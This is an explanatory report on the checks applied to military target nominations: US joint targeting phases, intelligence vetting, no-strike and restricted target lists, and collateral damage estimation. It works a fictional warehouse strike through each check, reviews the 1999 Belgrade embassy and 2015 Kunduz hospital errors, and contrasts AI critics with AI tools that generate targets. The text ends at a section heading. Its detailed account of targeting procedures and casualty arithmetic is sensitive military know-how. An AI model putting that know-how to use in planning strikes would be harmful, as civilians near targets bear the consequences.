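# Checks on military target nominations: no-strike lists, collateral damage estimates, legal review and AI critics

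## How a target is nominated, and what it means to critique a nomination

Before a planned air or missile strike, armed forces check the proposed target in several ways. Intelligence analysts nominate a place, person or object for attack and assemble a file on it, called the target package. Other staff compare the nomination with registers of protected places such as hospitals and schools, estimate the harm to civilians nearby and ask a military lawyer whether the attack would be lawful. A commander then decides whether to attack. In most of these checks, someone who did not write the analysts' case has the job of looking for flaws in it.

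The fullest public documents on targeting are American. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides targeting into six phases: a commander sets objectives, staff develop and rank targets, specialists work out which weapons would suit them, the commander approves the list and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the strikes, and analysts assess the results. Staffs can run several phases at once. The Joint Chiefs' *Target Development Standards* (2016) contains the working rules for the second phase, where most of the checking of intelligence takes place. The newest full public text of the US rules on no-strike lists and damage estimates dates from 2015, and no public copy of the version in force, from July 2024, is known.

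NATO uses a similar cycle but defines a target more broadly, as any area, object or person against which a force can use a capability to create an effect. The US definition covers only things that perform a function for the adversary, and the United States has entered a formal reservation on this point.

In a fictional case, analysts believe that the enemy keeps arms in a warehouse, and they nominate it as an arms store. An apartment block stands 60 metres from the warehouse, and a clinic stands 120 metres away. The imagery in the package is 140 days old.

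### The three legal duties

The law of war imposes three duties that the checks serve.

Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects as such. A warehouse is a civilian object unless it meets the treaty definition of a military objective, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff reproduce in their doctrine. Its nature, location, purpose or use must contribute effectively to military action, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Because those circumstances can change, the age of the imagery is a legal problem as well as an intelligence one. If the enemy moved the arms out three months ago, the building may have become an ordinary warehouse again.

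Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The attacker must weigh the harm to the people in the apartment block and the clinic against the value of destroying the arms, and the law gives no formula for comparing the two. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that AI tools may reduce this judgement to a numerical calculation, a worry that also applies to older methods of counting expected casualties.

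Precautions are the feasible steps that an attacker must take to avoid or reduce civilian harm: verifying the target, choosing a suitable weapon and time, warning civilians unless the attack depends on surprise, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful. This duty is separate from proportionality. A strike on the warehouse could be proportionate and still unlawful if the attacker could have achieved the same result with a smaller bomb or by striking when the clinic was empty.

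### From nomination to target list

Any US combatant command, military service or supporting agency can submit a nomination. Analysts then open an electronic target folder, the US form of the target package, and develop it in three stages. By the end of the second stage, the folder should show what the warehouse is, where it is, what it does for the enemy, which parts of it matter, what attacking it would achieve and which sources support these claims. Analysts add aimpoints, suggested weapons and the damage estimate mostly in the third stage.

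If the nearest civilian structure is within a standard radius of the target, analysts must also record in the folder what it is and its distance and direction from the target. If no civilian structure is within the radius, they must record that too. This rule is sensible because a blank field could mean either that they found nothing or that they didn't check.

The Joint Staff's slide briefing *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009) gives a one-line question for each review that follows. For the review of the nomination, the question is "Is this target developed?" Reviewers who work independently of the nominator check that the folder meets the development standards and, if it doesn't, return it with detailed feedback on why. This review largely tests whether the folder is complete and documented, and a well-documented folder can still be wrong.

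Vetting comes next, with the question "Does the intelligence support?" Four agencies vote as a matter of course: the Central Intelligence Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list nine elements for them to examine in the 2016 standards: the target's identification, location, function, description, functional characterisation, significance and critical elements, the expected effect of an attack on the wider enemy system, and the sourcing. Each agency votes within its own discipline and has four options:

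- It can concur.
- It can concur with comments, where it has found minor errors or has something to add.
- It can nonconcur, and must then give its reasons.
- It can abstain, and must then state that it lacks the expertise or the intelligence to judge.

The agencies normally have 10 working days to vote on a batch of about 20 targets, or 48 hours if the command can justify the urgency. Nobody may alter the intelligence in the folder during the session. If an agency doesn't respond, the command must record that it received no vote, rather than an abstention, and tell the commander or whoever has the authority to validate the targets.

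These rules are good, but they cover less than the word "vetting" might suggest. None of the nine elements concerns what is near the target, so four agencies could concur on the warehouse without anyone having considered the clinic. The 2009 briefing, however, did include nearby civilian objects among the things vetters examine.

Vetting is also optional. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs let commanders skip it but strongly advised against doing so. The 2018 doctrine instead emphasises that the agencies have limited capacity, so commanders should reserve vetting for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible dual use, meaning both a military and a civilian purpose. Capacity is a real constraint, but the commander has to pick out the risky targets from packages that nobody outside the command has examined, and a confidently written but mistaken package on the warehouse would not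 look risky. A commander may also attack a target despite an adverse vote.

Validation is a separate review of whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when forces may fire). A legal adviser makes a recommendation, and the validation authority decides. That authority is either the joint force commander or a general or admiral acting for the commander, typically the director of operations. A validated target goes on the joint target list, or on the restricted target list if it is lawful but subject to stated limits. The no-strike list is a register of protected places, separate from the target lists.

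Approval at this stage can lapse. Each command sets its own limit on how old the intelligence behind a listed target may be. Once a target passes that limit and comes off the list, it should go through vetting and validation again. In peacetime planning, the annotated images in the folder are rechecked every five years by default, unless other rules or operational need call for a shorter interval. In a crisis, staff must recheck the relevant images as quickly as possible before operations begin. The warehouse imagery, at 140 days old, is well within the five-year default. Its age would become an objection only if a tighter local limit applied or a reviewer asked what might have changed since then.

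### Weapon, estimate and decision

Once the warehouse is on the joint target list, it is valid for planning, but the force needs a second approval before engaging it. The force's air, land, maritime and special operations components pick targets from the lists and nominate them for a given period. Staff then merge the nominations into one ranked list for the commander.

Meanwhile, specialists choose the weapon, a task that US forces call weaponeering. They calculate which type of weapon, and how many, would produce the desired damage, given the target's size, shape and hardness and how the weapon would arrive. Trained and certified staff then prepare the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of harm to civilians and civilian objects that proceeds through several levels of detail. Each estimate applies to a specific pairing of weapon and target. The apartment block might lie inside the area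 at risk from one bomb but outside the area at risk from a smaller one, so staff need to make a new estimate if the weapon changes.

Under Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, a commander must not decide by numbers alone. If the expected harm exceeds criteria set for the region, the Secretary of Defense or the President decides. Otherwise the commander approves, rejects or changes the ranked list, and the components issue orders to the units.

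The staff judge advocate, the commander's military lawyer, conducts legal review during both the selection of targets and the assignment of forces. The doctrine requires a lawyer to be immediately available, but states only that commanders and staffs "should" consult that lawyer. Even after approval, the people carrying out the strike must confirm that the target is still valid and accurately located, and they must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful.

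### Targets that appear suddenly

The process described so far is deliberate targeting, which covers targets that planners know about in advance. Dynamic targeting covers targets that are discovered, or become reachable, during current operations, usually within the current 24 hours. Its steps are to find the target, fix its position and identity, track it, decide on it, engage it and assess the result. The fourth step, which US doctrine calls "target", includes validation, a check against the no-strike and restricted lists, the choice of weapon, the damage estimate and the decision.

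Most of the checks therefore remain on paper. The same general standards of diligence apply, but the Joint Chiefs accept that staff may know such a target in less detail. Vetting by the agencies is the check most obviously at risk, because even an expedited request gives them 48 hours, twice the usual span of current operations. A command can, however, ask for a faster response. Where one aircraft carries both the sensors and the weapons, its crew may find and attack a target with what the doctrine calls "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

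If the warehouse is already on a target list but not on today's schedule, it has a folder, a validation and perhaps a set of votes from the staff's earlier work. If a drone crew first finds it this afternoon, somebody has to make the case for and against attacking it in the same few hours or minutes.

### Critics and recommenders

A critic here is a person, procedure or program that compares someone else's proposal with a standard and returns objections. A recommender is a program that produces a proposal for a person to accept or reject.

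The distinction comes largely from medical computing. Around 1980 the typical medical expert system took in facts about a patient and returned a diagnosis or a treatment. Perry Miller, at Yale, reversed the order in the early 1980s with ATTENDING, a program for anaesthesia. The anaesthetist entered the patient's problems, the planned operation and a proposed anaesthetic plan, and ATTENDING returned a few paragraphs on the plan's risks and possible alternatives. Miller reasoned that medicine often allows several sound plans and that the doctor is responsible for the one chosen. At Stanford, Curtis Langlotz and Edward Shortliffe met the same problem with ONCOCIN, a program that recommended cancer chemotherapy. Doctors disliked having to override it over small differences, so Langlotz and Shortliffe adapted it to comment on the doctor's own plan.

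In *Survey of Expert Critiquing Systems* (1992), Barry Silverman describes a critic as a program that takes in a problem and a person's proposed solution, and returns what it finds wrong with the solution. It can step in before, during or after the work. Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues tested a critic that steps in during the work in *Interactive Critiquing as a Form of Decision Support* (1999). Their program flagged likely errors as blood-bank technologists worked out which antibodies a patient's blood contained. Technologists with the critic made fewer wrong identifications than those without it. The result is encouraging, but a laboratory can establish which antibodies a blood sample contains, while the contents of a warehouse often remain unknown even after a strike.

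Four tests separate a critic from other kinds of help:

1. It receives a finished human proposal. The analysts have already committed themselves to "arms store" and given their reasons.
2. It applies a stated standard, such as a limit on the age of imagery, which the analysts can look up and dispute.
3. It returns specific objections. "The imagery is 140 days old and no later source places arms in the building" is something an analyst can act on. A score of 62 out of 100 is not.
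4. It leaves the decision to someone else.

Vetting meets all four criteria fairly well. The folder is fixed, the nine elements are written down, an agency that does not concur must explain why, and the commander remains free to disagree. The option to abstain is worth copying in software because it separates "no objection" from "no basis for judging". The legal adviser also meets the criteria, but other checks fit less well. Those who review a new nomination can stop it, so they hold part of the decision. A damage estimate is only a forecast until someone compares it with a limit, and the no-strike list is a standard that a critic applies.

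Software that generates targets fails the first test, because the program proposes the target and people are left to find the faults. Dorsey describes a common assumption that errors in such tools matter less because a human will correct them. This assumes the human has enough time and independent information to critique the nomination. In the warehouse example, a program that reviews the analysts' case and misses the stale imagery leaves that case unchanged. But a program that nominates the building from the same imagery introduces the error itself, and can do so without any analyst ever having believed there were arms inside.

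## Checking a target against the no-strike and restricted lists

The simplest objection to a nominated target is that it is already on the no-strike list, the force's list of places it must not attack. Before a strike on the warehouse, staff have to compare its location with the list and see which listed places are nearby. Software can do most of the comparing, so the check's value depends mainly on what people have entered and whether those about to fire can see the list.

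The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the procedure. The 2024 version, which is not known to be public, may have changed some of the codes and approval rules.

### How a place gets onto the list

Each US geographic combatant command, the headquarters for one region of the world, keeps no-strike lists for the countries where it operates or has plans to. Almost anyone with relevant knowledge can propose an entry. An intelligence agency, a military unit, an allied force or the State Department might propose the clinic near the warehouse. Nominators with access to the military's intelligence database enter the proposal there, and others send the details to the command's no-strike coordinator. The Joint Chiefs warn commands to expect some of this information by phone, fax or email, or from visitors. Two parts of the Defense Intelligence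 Agency also have a standing duty to record sites for the lists, one covering embassies, schools, and religious, cultural and humanitarian sites, and the other covering medical facilities.

The nominator should supply the clinic's name, its coordinates and their accuracy, its perimeter, the source of the information and, if known, how many people work there and when. The entry also needs a five-digit function code, such as 43420 for a clinic, 49720 for an apartment complex or 77810 for an embassy. The code determines which analytic centre reviews the nomination and later lets staff find every clinic in a country with one database query. A wrong code can therefore keep a place off a list even if its recorded location is correct.

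Analysts map the clinic's centre and the corners of its outline. They need the outline because a hospital can cover several hectares. If the database holds only a central point, a bomb could hit an outlying ward even though the measured distance to the hospital looked safe. The Joint Chiefs require coordinates for a protected place to be as accurate as those for a target, and they rank the acceptable sources, with stereo imagery at the top. Standard imagery at 5- or 10-metre resolution is too coarse for the automated damage tools.

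The responsible analytic centre then checks the code and approves the nomination. The Defense Intelligence Agency supervises these centres and looks for errors such as two records for one building, or an identification number attached to the wrong name. The command then consults its lawyers, civil affairs staff and allied liaison officers. The regional commander approves the list and must distribute it to every level of the command.

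A command can also list a place before anyone has verified it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this "a prudent action" when the place is at risk. They are right, because a mistaken entry delays a strike, which is less serious than a strike that can kill the people inside a place left off the list.

Coverage of protected places is uneven by design, because analysts search some areas before others. If there is a target list, they use it to decide where to look first. Without a target list or some other defined area of interest, they start with the national and regional capitals, then move to cities of more than 250,000 people, more than 100,000 and more than 20,000, and finally everywhere else. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an earlier version of the rules, warns commands in a footnote that they cannot count on equally detailed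 records for countries outside the intelligence priorities. If the warehouse is in a small town in such a country, the clinic may have no entry.

Staff can start a list by querying the database for a core set of codes. These cover medical facilities, schools, embassies, religious and cultural sites, refugee camps, prisons, dams and a few other types, but not housing. The list will therefore include the clinic, but not the apartment block unless the command adds a code for housing.

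### Protected places and restricted targets

The core codes come from Category I, the more sensitive of two categories. It includes hospitals and clinics, schools, embassies, places of worship, museums, refugee camps, prisons, property of bodies such as the United Nations and the Red Cross, facilities that support astronauts, and plants or dams whose destruction could release poison or floodwater. Category II contains the remaining protected facilities, including homes, hotels, stadiums, markets, power stations, police stations, banks, and civilian food storage sites.

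This ranking reflects legal and political sensitivity, not the number of people at risk. At three in the morning, the apartment block might hold a hundred people while the clinic is empty, so a reviewer who looks only at Category I would miss most of the people near the warehouse.

Restricted targets, unlike protected places, are lawful to attack, but a command limits how its forces may attack them, for operational, political, environmental or other reasons. It might spare an enemy radio station because its intelligence staff learn more by listening to it than the force would gain by destroying it. Each entry on the restricted target list gives the limits, the reason for them, the command or agency that asked for them and the person who can approve an attack. The warehouse could go on this list with a condition that nobody strikes it while the clinic is open.

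An attack on a restricted target can be acceptable under conditions on timing or weapons, but a working clinic is not a lawful target regardless of when or how it is attacked.

### Running the warehouse through the check

Staff must compare the warehouse with the latest no-strike list before an attack, even if a check last month found no match. The rule also applies to targets that appear suddenly.

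The lists must also agree with each other, so whenever someone changes the no-strike, restricted or joint target list, the command must compare it with the other two. Suppose an aid agency starts storing flour in the warehouse and gets the building onto the no-strike list. The comparison should then show that the warehouse is also on the joint target list, and somebody has to decide which entry is right.

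The third task is to search the area around the target. Battle-management software can show the no-strike list on a map of planned strikes, and a program could extend the search to other map sources. Around the warehouse, staff should find the clinic at 120 metres and, if the command has included housing on the list, the apartment block at 60 metres. The damage estimate then covers whether a strike would endanger either building.

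Suppose the warehouse itself is on the list as a food store, code 58900. The strike cannot go ahead in the ordinary way until the command changes the building's status. The match shows that somebody once had reason to think the building was civilian. The analysts may still be right, because the enemy could have moved arms in after the entry was made. The reviewer should ask when the entry was made, what source it was based on, and whether the target package explains the change. A package that never mentions food suggests that the analysts did not know about the earlier use, which is worse than knowing about it and having evidence that it ended.

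Suppose the list has a **near match**, such as a food store 40 metres from the warehouse, where the imagery shows an empty yard. There may once have been a second building. More likely, someone plotted the warehouse badly, and the food store and the supposed arms store are the same place. List entries should include the method used to derive the coordinates, so the reviewer can see whether a 40-metre error is plausible. Similar names and duplicate identification numbers may also mean that two records describe the same place. If the near match is a real neighbour, like the clinic, it doesn't affect the identification of the warehouse, but it belongs in the damage estimate.

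The reviewer learns least when the target matches no entry. Analysts may have examined the warehouse and found no protected use, or nobody may have examined it at all. Its entry may have the wrong code or coordinates, or a recent update may not have reached the copy of the list in use. The categories also have gaps. They include food stores but have no code for an ordinary commercial warehouse, such as one full of furniture, which is equally a civilian object under the law of war.

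A building's absence from the no-strike list is only weak evidence that it is military. Suppose a town has 100 large storage buildings. The enemy uses 10, and the no-strike list includes half of the other 90. Removing the listed buildings leaves 55, of which 45 are civilian, so passing the check raises the chance that a building is military from 10% to about 18%. The case that the warehouse holds arms must therefore come from evidence about the warehouse itself, and a package should never give "not on the no-strike list" as a reason to think a place is military.

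### How a place loses its protection

A listed place can become a lawful target if the enemy uses it for military purposes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the example of a school that stores weapons. Even then, under the First Geneva Convention, a hospital loses its protection only if the enemy ignores a warning from the attacker, which must set a reasonable time limit where appropriate.

Unless higher authority decides otherwise, only the regional combatant commander or a designated representative can change the status of a place on the list. If the warehouse were listed as a food store, the process would run roughly as follows:

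1. The command asks the responsible analytic centre to recognise the new use.
2. Analysts create a second database record with a code for the military function. The original civilian code stays in the database beside it.
3. The command takes the building off the no-strike list, records the time and the reason, and puts it on the joint target list or the restricted target list.
4. Only then can a commander approve a strike.

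Many places are dual-use. The warehouse, for example, might store both rifles and flour. The commander has to determine its main function from current intelligence, and the operation's rules of engagement determine whether forces may attack dual-use places at all. Even if they may, civilians inside the building still count as civilians in the casualty estimate. Without this rule, a change in the warehouse's status would remove its workers from the estimate.

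Forces can attack a listed place before anyone has moved it to a target list if intelligence confirms its military use and the strike is urgent, or if troops are taking fire from it. These exceptions waive only the change to the lists, and the place must still have lost its protection under the law of war. Orders from the Secretary of Defense can narrow the exceptions. The exception for troops under fire is reasonable when, for example, a platoon is being shot at from a school roof. The exception for urgent intelligence is riskier because it removes a review when the evidence is newest and the fewest people have seen it.

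A site can also regain its protection, for example if the enemy removes the rifles from the warehouse and it goes back to storing food. Yet the Joint Chiefs only recommend periodic reviews of sites that have lost their protected status. After 12 months with no sign of a return to civilian use, commands should work with the analytic centres to delete the civilian record, although the centres keep the deleted entry under review. This keeps the database tidy, but anyone who checks it after the deletion will see an arms store with no record of its civilian use.

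A military base can contain protected places, such as a clinic, a school, family housing or a chapel. The Joint Chiefs require staff to assume that such a place still serves its protected function unless they have confirmed otherwise. Analysts must map it separately from the base and give it its own code, a rule relevant to the later strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Without a separate outline, a search of the no-strike list will not find a school inside a base's perimeter. Forces can still attack lawful targets nearby if the attack is proportionate.

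### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists and injuring 20 embassy staff. The crew hit the building they had been assigned. *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (1999) gives the official findings that Thomas Pickering, the US Under Secretary of State, presented to the Chinese government that June.

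The intended target was the headquarters of the Yugoslav Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a military purchasing agency. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had its street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but not its coordinates. To find the building, an intelligence officer drew parallel lines to Bulevar Umetnosti from three landmarks with known addresses, including two hotels, on a street about a mile to the east. The officer wrongly assumed that the house numbers ran the same way on both streets, and so placed the headquarters at the embassy, about 300 metres from its real location.

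A check against what US officials called the "no-hit list" should have caught this, because the coordinates in the package were those of an embassy. But the databases still listed the embassy at its pre-1996 address in another part of the city. The CIA's director, George Tenet (1999), put the distance at about four miles in *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*. The new address was in the phone book and on the diplomatic list. American officials had visited the building, and a 1997 intelligence report gave the correct address, but nobody had entered it in the databases.

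Comparing one database with another did not help. Pickering explained that officials had not built the target and no-hit databases independently, so both contained the same outdated address. Reviewers at the US European Command also compared the coordinates on the target's data sheet with those a mapping analyst had entered in the database, and the two matched because they had the same origin. Pickering called this a "circular process". The search for protected places nearby found none for the same reason.

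Tenet attributed the bad data to the agencies' priorities. They had designed their databases to catalogue targets rather than places to avoid, and the unrewarding work of maintaining them was often the first thing managers cut. In *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, Deputy Secretary of Defense John Hamre (1999) judged the no-strike system sound in concept but inadequate in practice, because it depended on databases that nobody had kept up to date. He also found that senior officers did not normally question a target's location during approval, though he thought they would have done so if the folder had described how the analyst found the building.

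Pickering and Tenet both believed that an accurate database would have exposed the mistake. They were very likely right, but only because the wrong building happened to be an embassy. If the faulty method had led to an unlisted insurance office, even a perfectly maintained list of embassies, schools and hospitals would not have stopped the strike. The no-strike list is a check on whether a location is protected, so it can reveal a misplaced target only when the wrong location happens to be on the list.

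One CIA officer, who was not responsible for the target, doubted that the building was the directorate's headquarters, which the officer remembered as being a block away. The officer telephoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike. Later evidence supported the doubt, but the officer left for training without managing to pass that evidence on. When the officer called again on 7 May, the aircraft was already on its way, and the staff in Europe understood that the building was still a legitimate target even if it wasn't the headquarters. The officer never suspected that the building was an embassy, and nobody senior enough to stop the attack heard about the doubt.

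Afterwards, the US government required its agencies to report when foreign embassies moved or opened. It also set up procedures for making critical database updates quickly and promised to ask other governments for the locations of their buildings in future conflicts. These measures bring in information from outside the targeting system, which the circular check lacked.

### The hospital in Kunduz, 2015

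On 3 October 2015 an AC-130U gunship, an aircraft with heavy guns that fire from its side, attacked a trauma hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The hospital was correctly included on the no-strike list. The crew was supporting US special forces and their Afghan partners, and meant to hit a Taliban-controlled compound about 400 metres away.

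US Central Command (CENTCOM) later published the investigation's findings in its *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. According to the summary, MSF had given the correct coordinates to several US officials, and staff had properly entered them in the no-strike database, but the crew did not have ready access to it during the attack. The hospital roughly matched the physical description of the compound, and it had no recognised medical symbol that the crew could readily see at night.

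The gunship opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. MSF staff began calling US officials at about 2:19, but the special forces commander on the ground did not halt the attack until about 2:38. The investigation found at least 30 deaths, and MSF later raised its count to 42. Investigators blamed human error, process and equipment failures, and fatigue. The US commander in Afghanistan concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but did not conclude that these failures amounted to a war crime, because the investigation had found them unintentional.

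The Kunduz case shows why the exact location checked matters. A search on the Taliban compound would have shown a hospital 400 metres away, but no match for the compound itself. To catch the error, someone had to check the coordinates of the building the gunship was aiming at. The same applied in Belgrade, where the package named a lawful target but gave the coordinates of an embassy. A reviewer should therefore search on the point where the weapon will land, and repeat the search if that point changes, because the earlier result no longer applies.

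CENTCOM (2016) reported that after the strike, staff verified the coordinates of MSF and similar facilities, and aircraft in Afghanistan began carrying the no-strike database so that crews would depend less on communications after take-off. The commander also issued an order reinforcing the use of the list. Loading the data before take-off addresses the lack of access in Kunduz, but the aircraft's copy would not include a clinic added to the list during the flight.

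### The new database

The 2015 procedure relies on the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which holds the records of both targets and protected places. MIDB dates from the 1980s and requires much manual work. The Defense Intelligence Agency designed its cloud-based replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), to automate routine work and support the use of AI on large amounts of data. Breaking Defense (2023) reported in November that the agency expected MARS to start operating in spring 2024 and reach full capability in 2025. An official quoted in Defense Daily's *DIA’s New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability* later expected full capability in early 2026, when the agency would retire MIDB.

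Automation could help with the neglected maintenance that Tenet described, for example by adding a new embassy address from a report that no analyst had time to enter. But if software fills in the target records and the no-strike records from the same source, a single mistake will end up in both, as it did in Belgrade.

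## Estimating civilian harm before a strike

The search around the warehouse found an apartment block 60 metres away and a clinic 120 metres away. The next check is the collateral damage estimate, in which an analyst works out whether the planned weapon would endanger people in those buildings and, if so, how many it might kill or injure.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the US method in the same 2015 instruction that covers no-strike lists. The 2024 edition may differ in its details but seems to keep the same structure. The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) still has a lesson on each of the method's five levels of analysis. The course lasts five days, and students must score at least 80% on both a practical and a written exam to qualify.

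Schools in several allied countries, including France's national targeting centre at Creil, use the same teaching material, so analysts who train there learn the American calculation. But French commanders need not accept the same amount of harm, because each operation's orders, not the US method, set the casualty limits. Two allies could both estimate that a strike would probably injure ten civilians and still make different decisions about whether to carry it out.

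### Five questions

The Joint Chiefs of Staff reduce the method to five questions that somebody must answer before an attack:

1. Has anyone positively identified the target, meaning established to the required standard that it is what the package says it is?
2. Are there civilians, protected places, human shields or hazards such as toxic chemicals within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Would a different weapon, or a different way of using it, spare them and still accomplish the mission?
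4. If not, how many civilian casualties is the attack likely to cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

The 2015 edition reworded the first question to make clear that identifying the target is mainly the job of people other than the analyst who prepares the estimate. The analyst confirms that someone has identified the target, and stops if nobody has. The estimate therefore relies on the claim in the package that the warehouse is an arms store, even though misidentification, which the next section discusses, causes most incidents of civilian harm.

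The fifth question includes the proportionality judgement, and no step of the calculation answers it. The analyst works on the second, third and fourth questions.

### Drawing the hazard area

At each of the first four levels, the analyst looks up a radius in a restricted table and measures it from the target's outline or from the aimpoint. The ground inside is the collateral hazard area. If it contains no civilian or protected object, the result is "low" and the analysis normally ends. Otherwise, the result is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, which uses more specific assumptions and usually a smaller radius.

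The radius has two parts. One is the distance at which the weapon's effects fall to an accepted level of risk. The other is an allowance for missing, which combines the weapon's delivery error with the error in the target's measured location:

total error = √(delivery error² + location error²)

Each error is the radius of a circle that should contain 90% of cases. For example, hypothetical errors of 6 and 8 metres combine to give 10 metres. This allowance covers ordinary imprecision in measuring the right place, but no table allows for a 300-metre mistake like the one in Belgrade.

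The Joint Chiefs of Staff publish the accepted risk but not the radii. At Levels 1 to 3, a person at the edge of the area should have less than a 10% chance of a wound serious enough to need treatment at a medical facility. This figure is for a person standing unprotected on open, rolling ground in a summer-weight uniform.

Level 4 instead tests whether the blast would cause less than 1% "fractional structural damage" to neighbouring buildings. At this level, analysts assume that civilians are indoors and that the weapon will normally explode inside the target or underground, so that the building or the ground absorbs most of the fragments. The main danger is then a collapsing building. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that nobody had characterised the effects of debris thrown out by a blast, although operations had shown it to be a significant hazard.

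A "low" result therefore still leaves some risk that people will be hurt. If 20 people stood just outside the Level 3 line and each had a 9% chance of a serious wound, the expected number of serious wounds would be almost two. The real figure should usually be lower, because the tables round distances up and, for guided weapons, assume the least accurate guidance system.

### The warehouse at each level

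All the radii and casualty figures in this table are invented and do not describe any real weapon.

| Level | What the analyst assumes | Radius | Result for the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial analysis | Almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory | 500 m | High: the block, the clinic and many other buildings are inside |
| 2. General analysis | Any guided weapon of a broad type | 300 m | High: the block and the clinic are inside |
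| 3. Weaponeering analysis | One particular warhead and fuse setting | 130 m | High: the block and the clinic are inside |
| 4. Refined analysis | The same warhead exploding inside the warehouse, with civilians indoors | 75 m | High: half of the block is inside, the clinic is not |
| 5. Casualty analysis | A given number of people in the affected part of the block | 75 m | 10 casualties at night, 4 by day |

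Level 1 is the crudest calculation, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff call it the most important and complex step, because the analyst has to find out what is there. Besides drawing the area, the analyst confirms that the rules of engagement allow the attack, checks whether the target also has a civilian use, and looks for anything that could release poison, fire or floodwater. A dual-use target goes to Level 5 however small the weapon. Buildings of any size count unless they are clearly uninhabitable, like an animal pen or a house without a roof.

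At Levels 2 to 4, the analyst and the weapons specialist look for a version of the attack that does less harm. The Joint Chiefs authorise five techniques: delayed fusing, air-burst fusing, choice of attack direction, shielding by intervening structures or terrain, and moving the aimpoint. Each extra restriction can make the attack more likely to fail or put the aircrew at greater risk, so a commander has a reason to prefer an estimate of "low" at an early level.

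Competent analysts can reach different results from the same facts. Suppose a flimsy house stands 85 metres from the warehouse, beyond the sturdier apartment block. One analyst might use the radius for the apartment block, because it is nearest, and leave the house out. Another might use the larger radius for the weakest building, which would include the house and raise the estimate. A third might assess each building separately. The Joint Chiefs allow all three approaches but require the analyst to tell the commander about the assumptions and record them in the target folder, where a reviewer should read them before looking at the estimate.

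Level 4 works only for people indoors. If the 130-metre area contained a market or a row of tents, the analyst would have to count the people there at Level 5, using the larger Level 3 radius.

### Imagery older than 90 days

The 140-day-old warehouse imagery was recent enough for the target folder, but the damage estimate calls for imagery less than 90 days old. An analyst who cannot meet that limit must present the additional risk to the commander.

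This rule only requires disclosure, so the strike can still go ahead if the commander accepts the risk. It also applies when the analyst is looking for civilian objects near the target, so it mainly concerns changes in the neighbourhood. An analyst could report the age of the picture as a warning about the apartment block without anyone asking whether the arms are still in the warehouse.

"Imagery 50 days over the limit" would meet the requirement, but it would give the commander little basis for a decision. A better objection would be that fighting reached the next town two months ago, that displaced people have been moving through the area since, and that nobody has looked at the warehouse or the surrounding streets in that time. The commander could then order a new image or decide that the target cannot wait.

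### Counting the casualties

At Level 5 the analyst fills in a worksheet with one line for each affected building. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the formula:

casualty estimate = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The first term comes from the building's size. Suppose the apartment block is 100 feet long and 50 feet wide, with four floors, for a total of 20,000 square feet. Its short end faces the warehouse, and about half of the building lies within the 75-metre radius, so the affected area is about 10,000 square feet.

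The second term comes from a table of population densities, which each regional command is responsible for. The table lists building types, such as apartments, schools and warehouses, with separate figures for day, night and special events like religious holidays. This example uses 4 people per 1,000 square feet at night and 1.5 by day.

The casualty factor is the share of those people likely to become casualties, and it can only be 1.0 or 0.25. A neighbouring building gets 0.25 if only the outer half of the hazard area reaches it. Here the outer half runs from 37.5 to 75 metres and the block begins at 60 metres, so its factor is 0.25.

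- **Night:** 10 × 4 × 0.25 = 10 casualties.
- **Day:** 10 × 1.5 × 0.25 = 3.75, which the analyst rounds up to 4.

"Casualties" includes the injured as well as the dead, so the night figure is not a forecast of ten deaths.

The formula is simple enough to work out by hand, which helps when time is short, but its estimates can change abruptly at the boundaries. If the block stood 38 metres from the warehouse, all of it would be in the outer half of the hazard area, and the night estimate would be 20. At 37 metres, one corner of the building would cross into the inner half, the factor would become 1.0 for everyone inside, and the estimate would jump to 80, even though the real danger doesn't quadruple over one metre. A reviewer should check how close each building is to a boundary, particularly since analysts measure these distances from imagery.

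The density figure matters as much as the distance. If families who fled the fighting have moved in with relatives and doubled the block's population, the correct nighttime estimate is 20 rather than 10. Analysts can replace the table's figure with one based on direct observation of when people come and go, which intelligence staff call pattern of life. The Joint Chiefs warn against presenting the result as a precise casualty count.

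The last step in the 2015 method is to compare the estimate with the casualty threshold, the number above which a strike needs higher approval. With a threshold of 5, only the day attack passes. The analyst would report "low" at Level 5 with the restriction "day attack only", even though the analyst expects that attack to kill or injure four civilians. With a threshold of 3, both attacks fail, the result is "high", and the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President unless orders have delegated it.

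In this case, the daytime restriction also moves the strike to the hours when the clinic has patients and people are walking to it. The clinic is outside the 75-metre area and the worksheet does not include passers-by, so the estimate falls from 10 to 4 even though more people are in the street. If the command has also forbidden strikes while the clinic is open, the two limits may leave very few permitted hours.

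### Families in the warehouse

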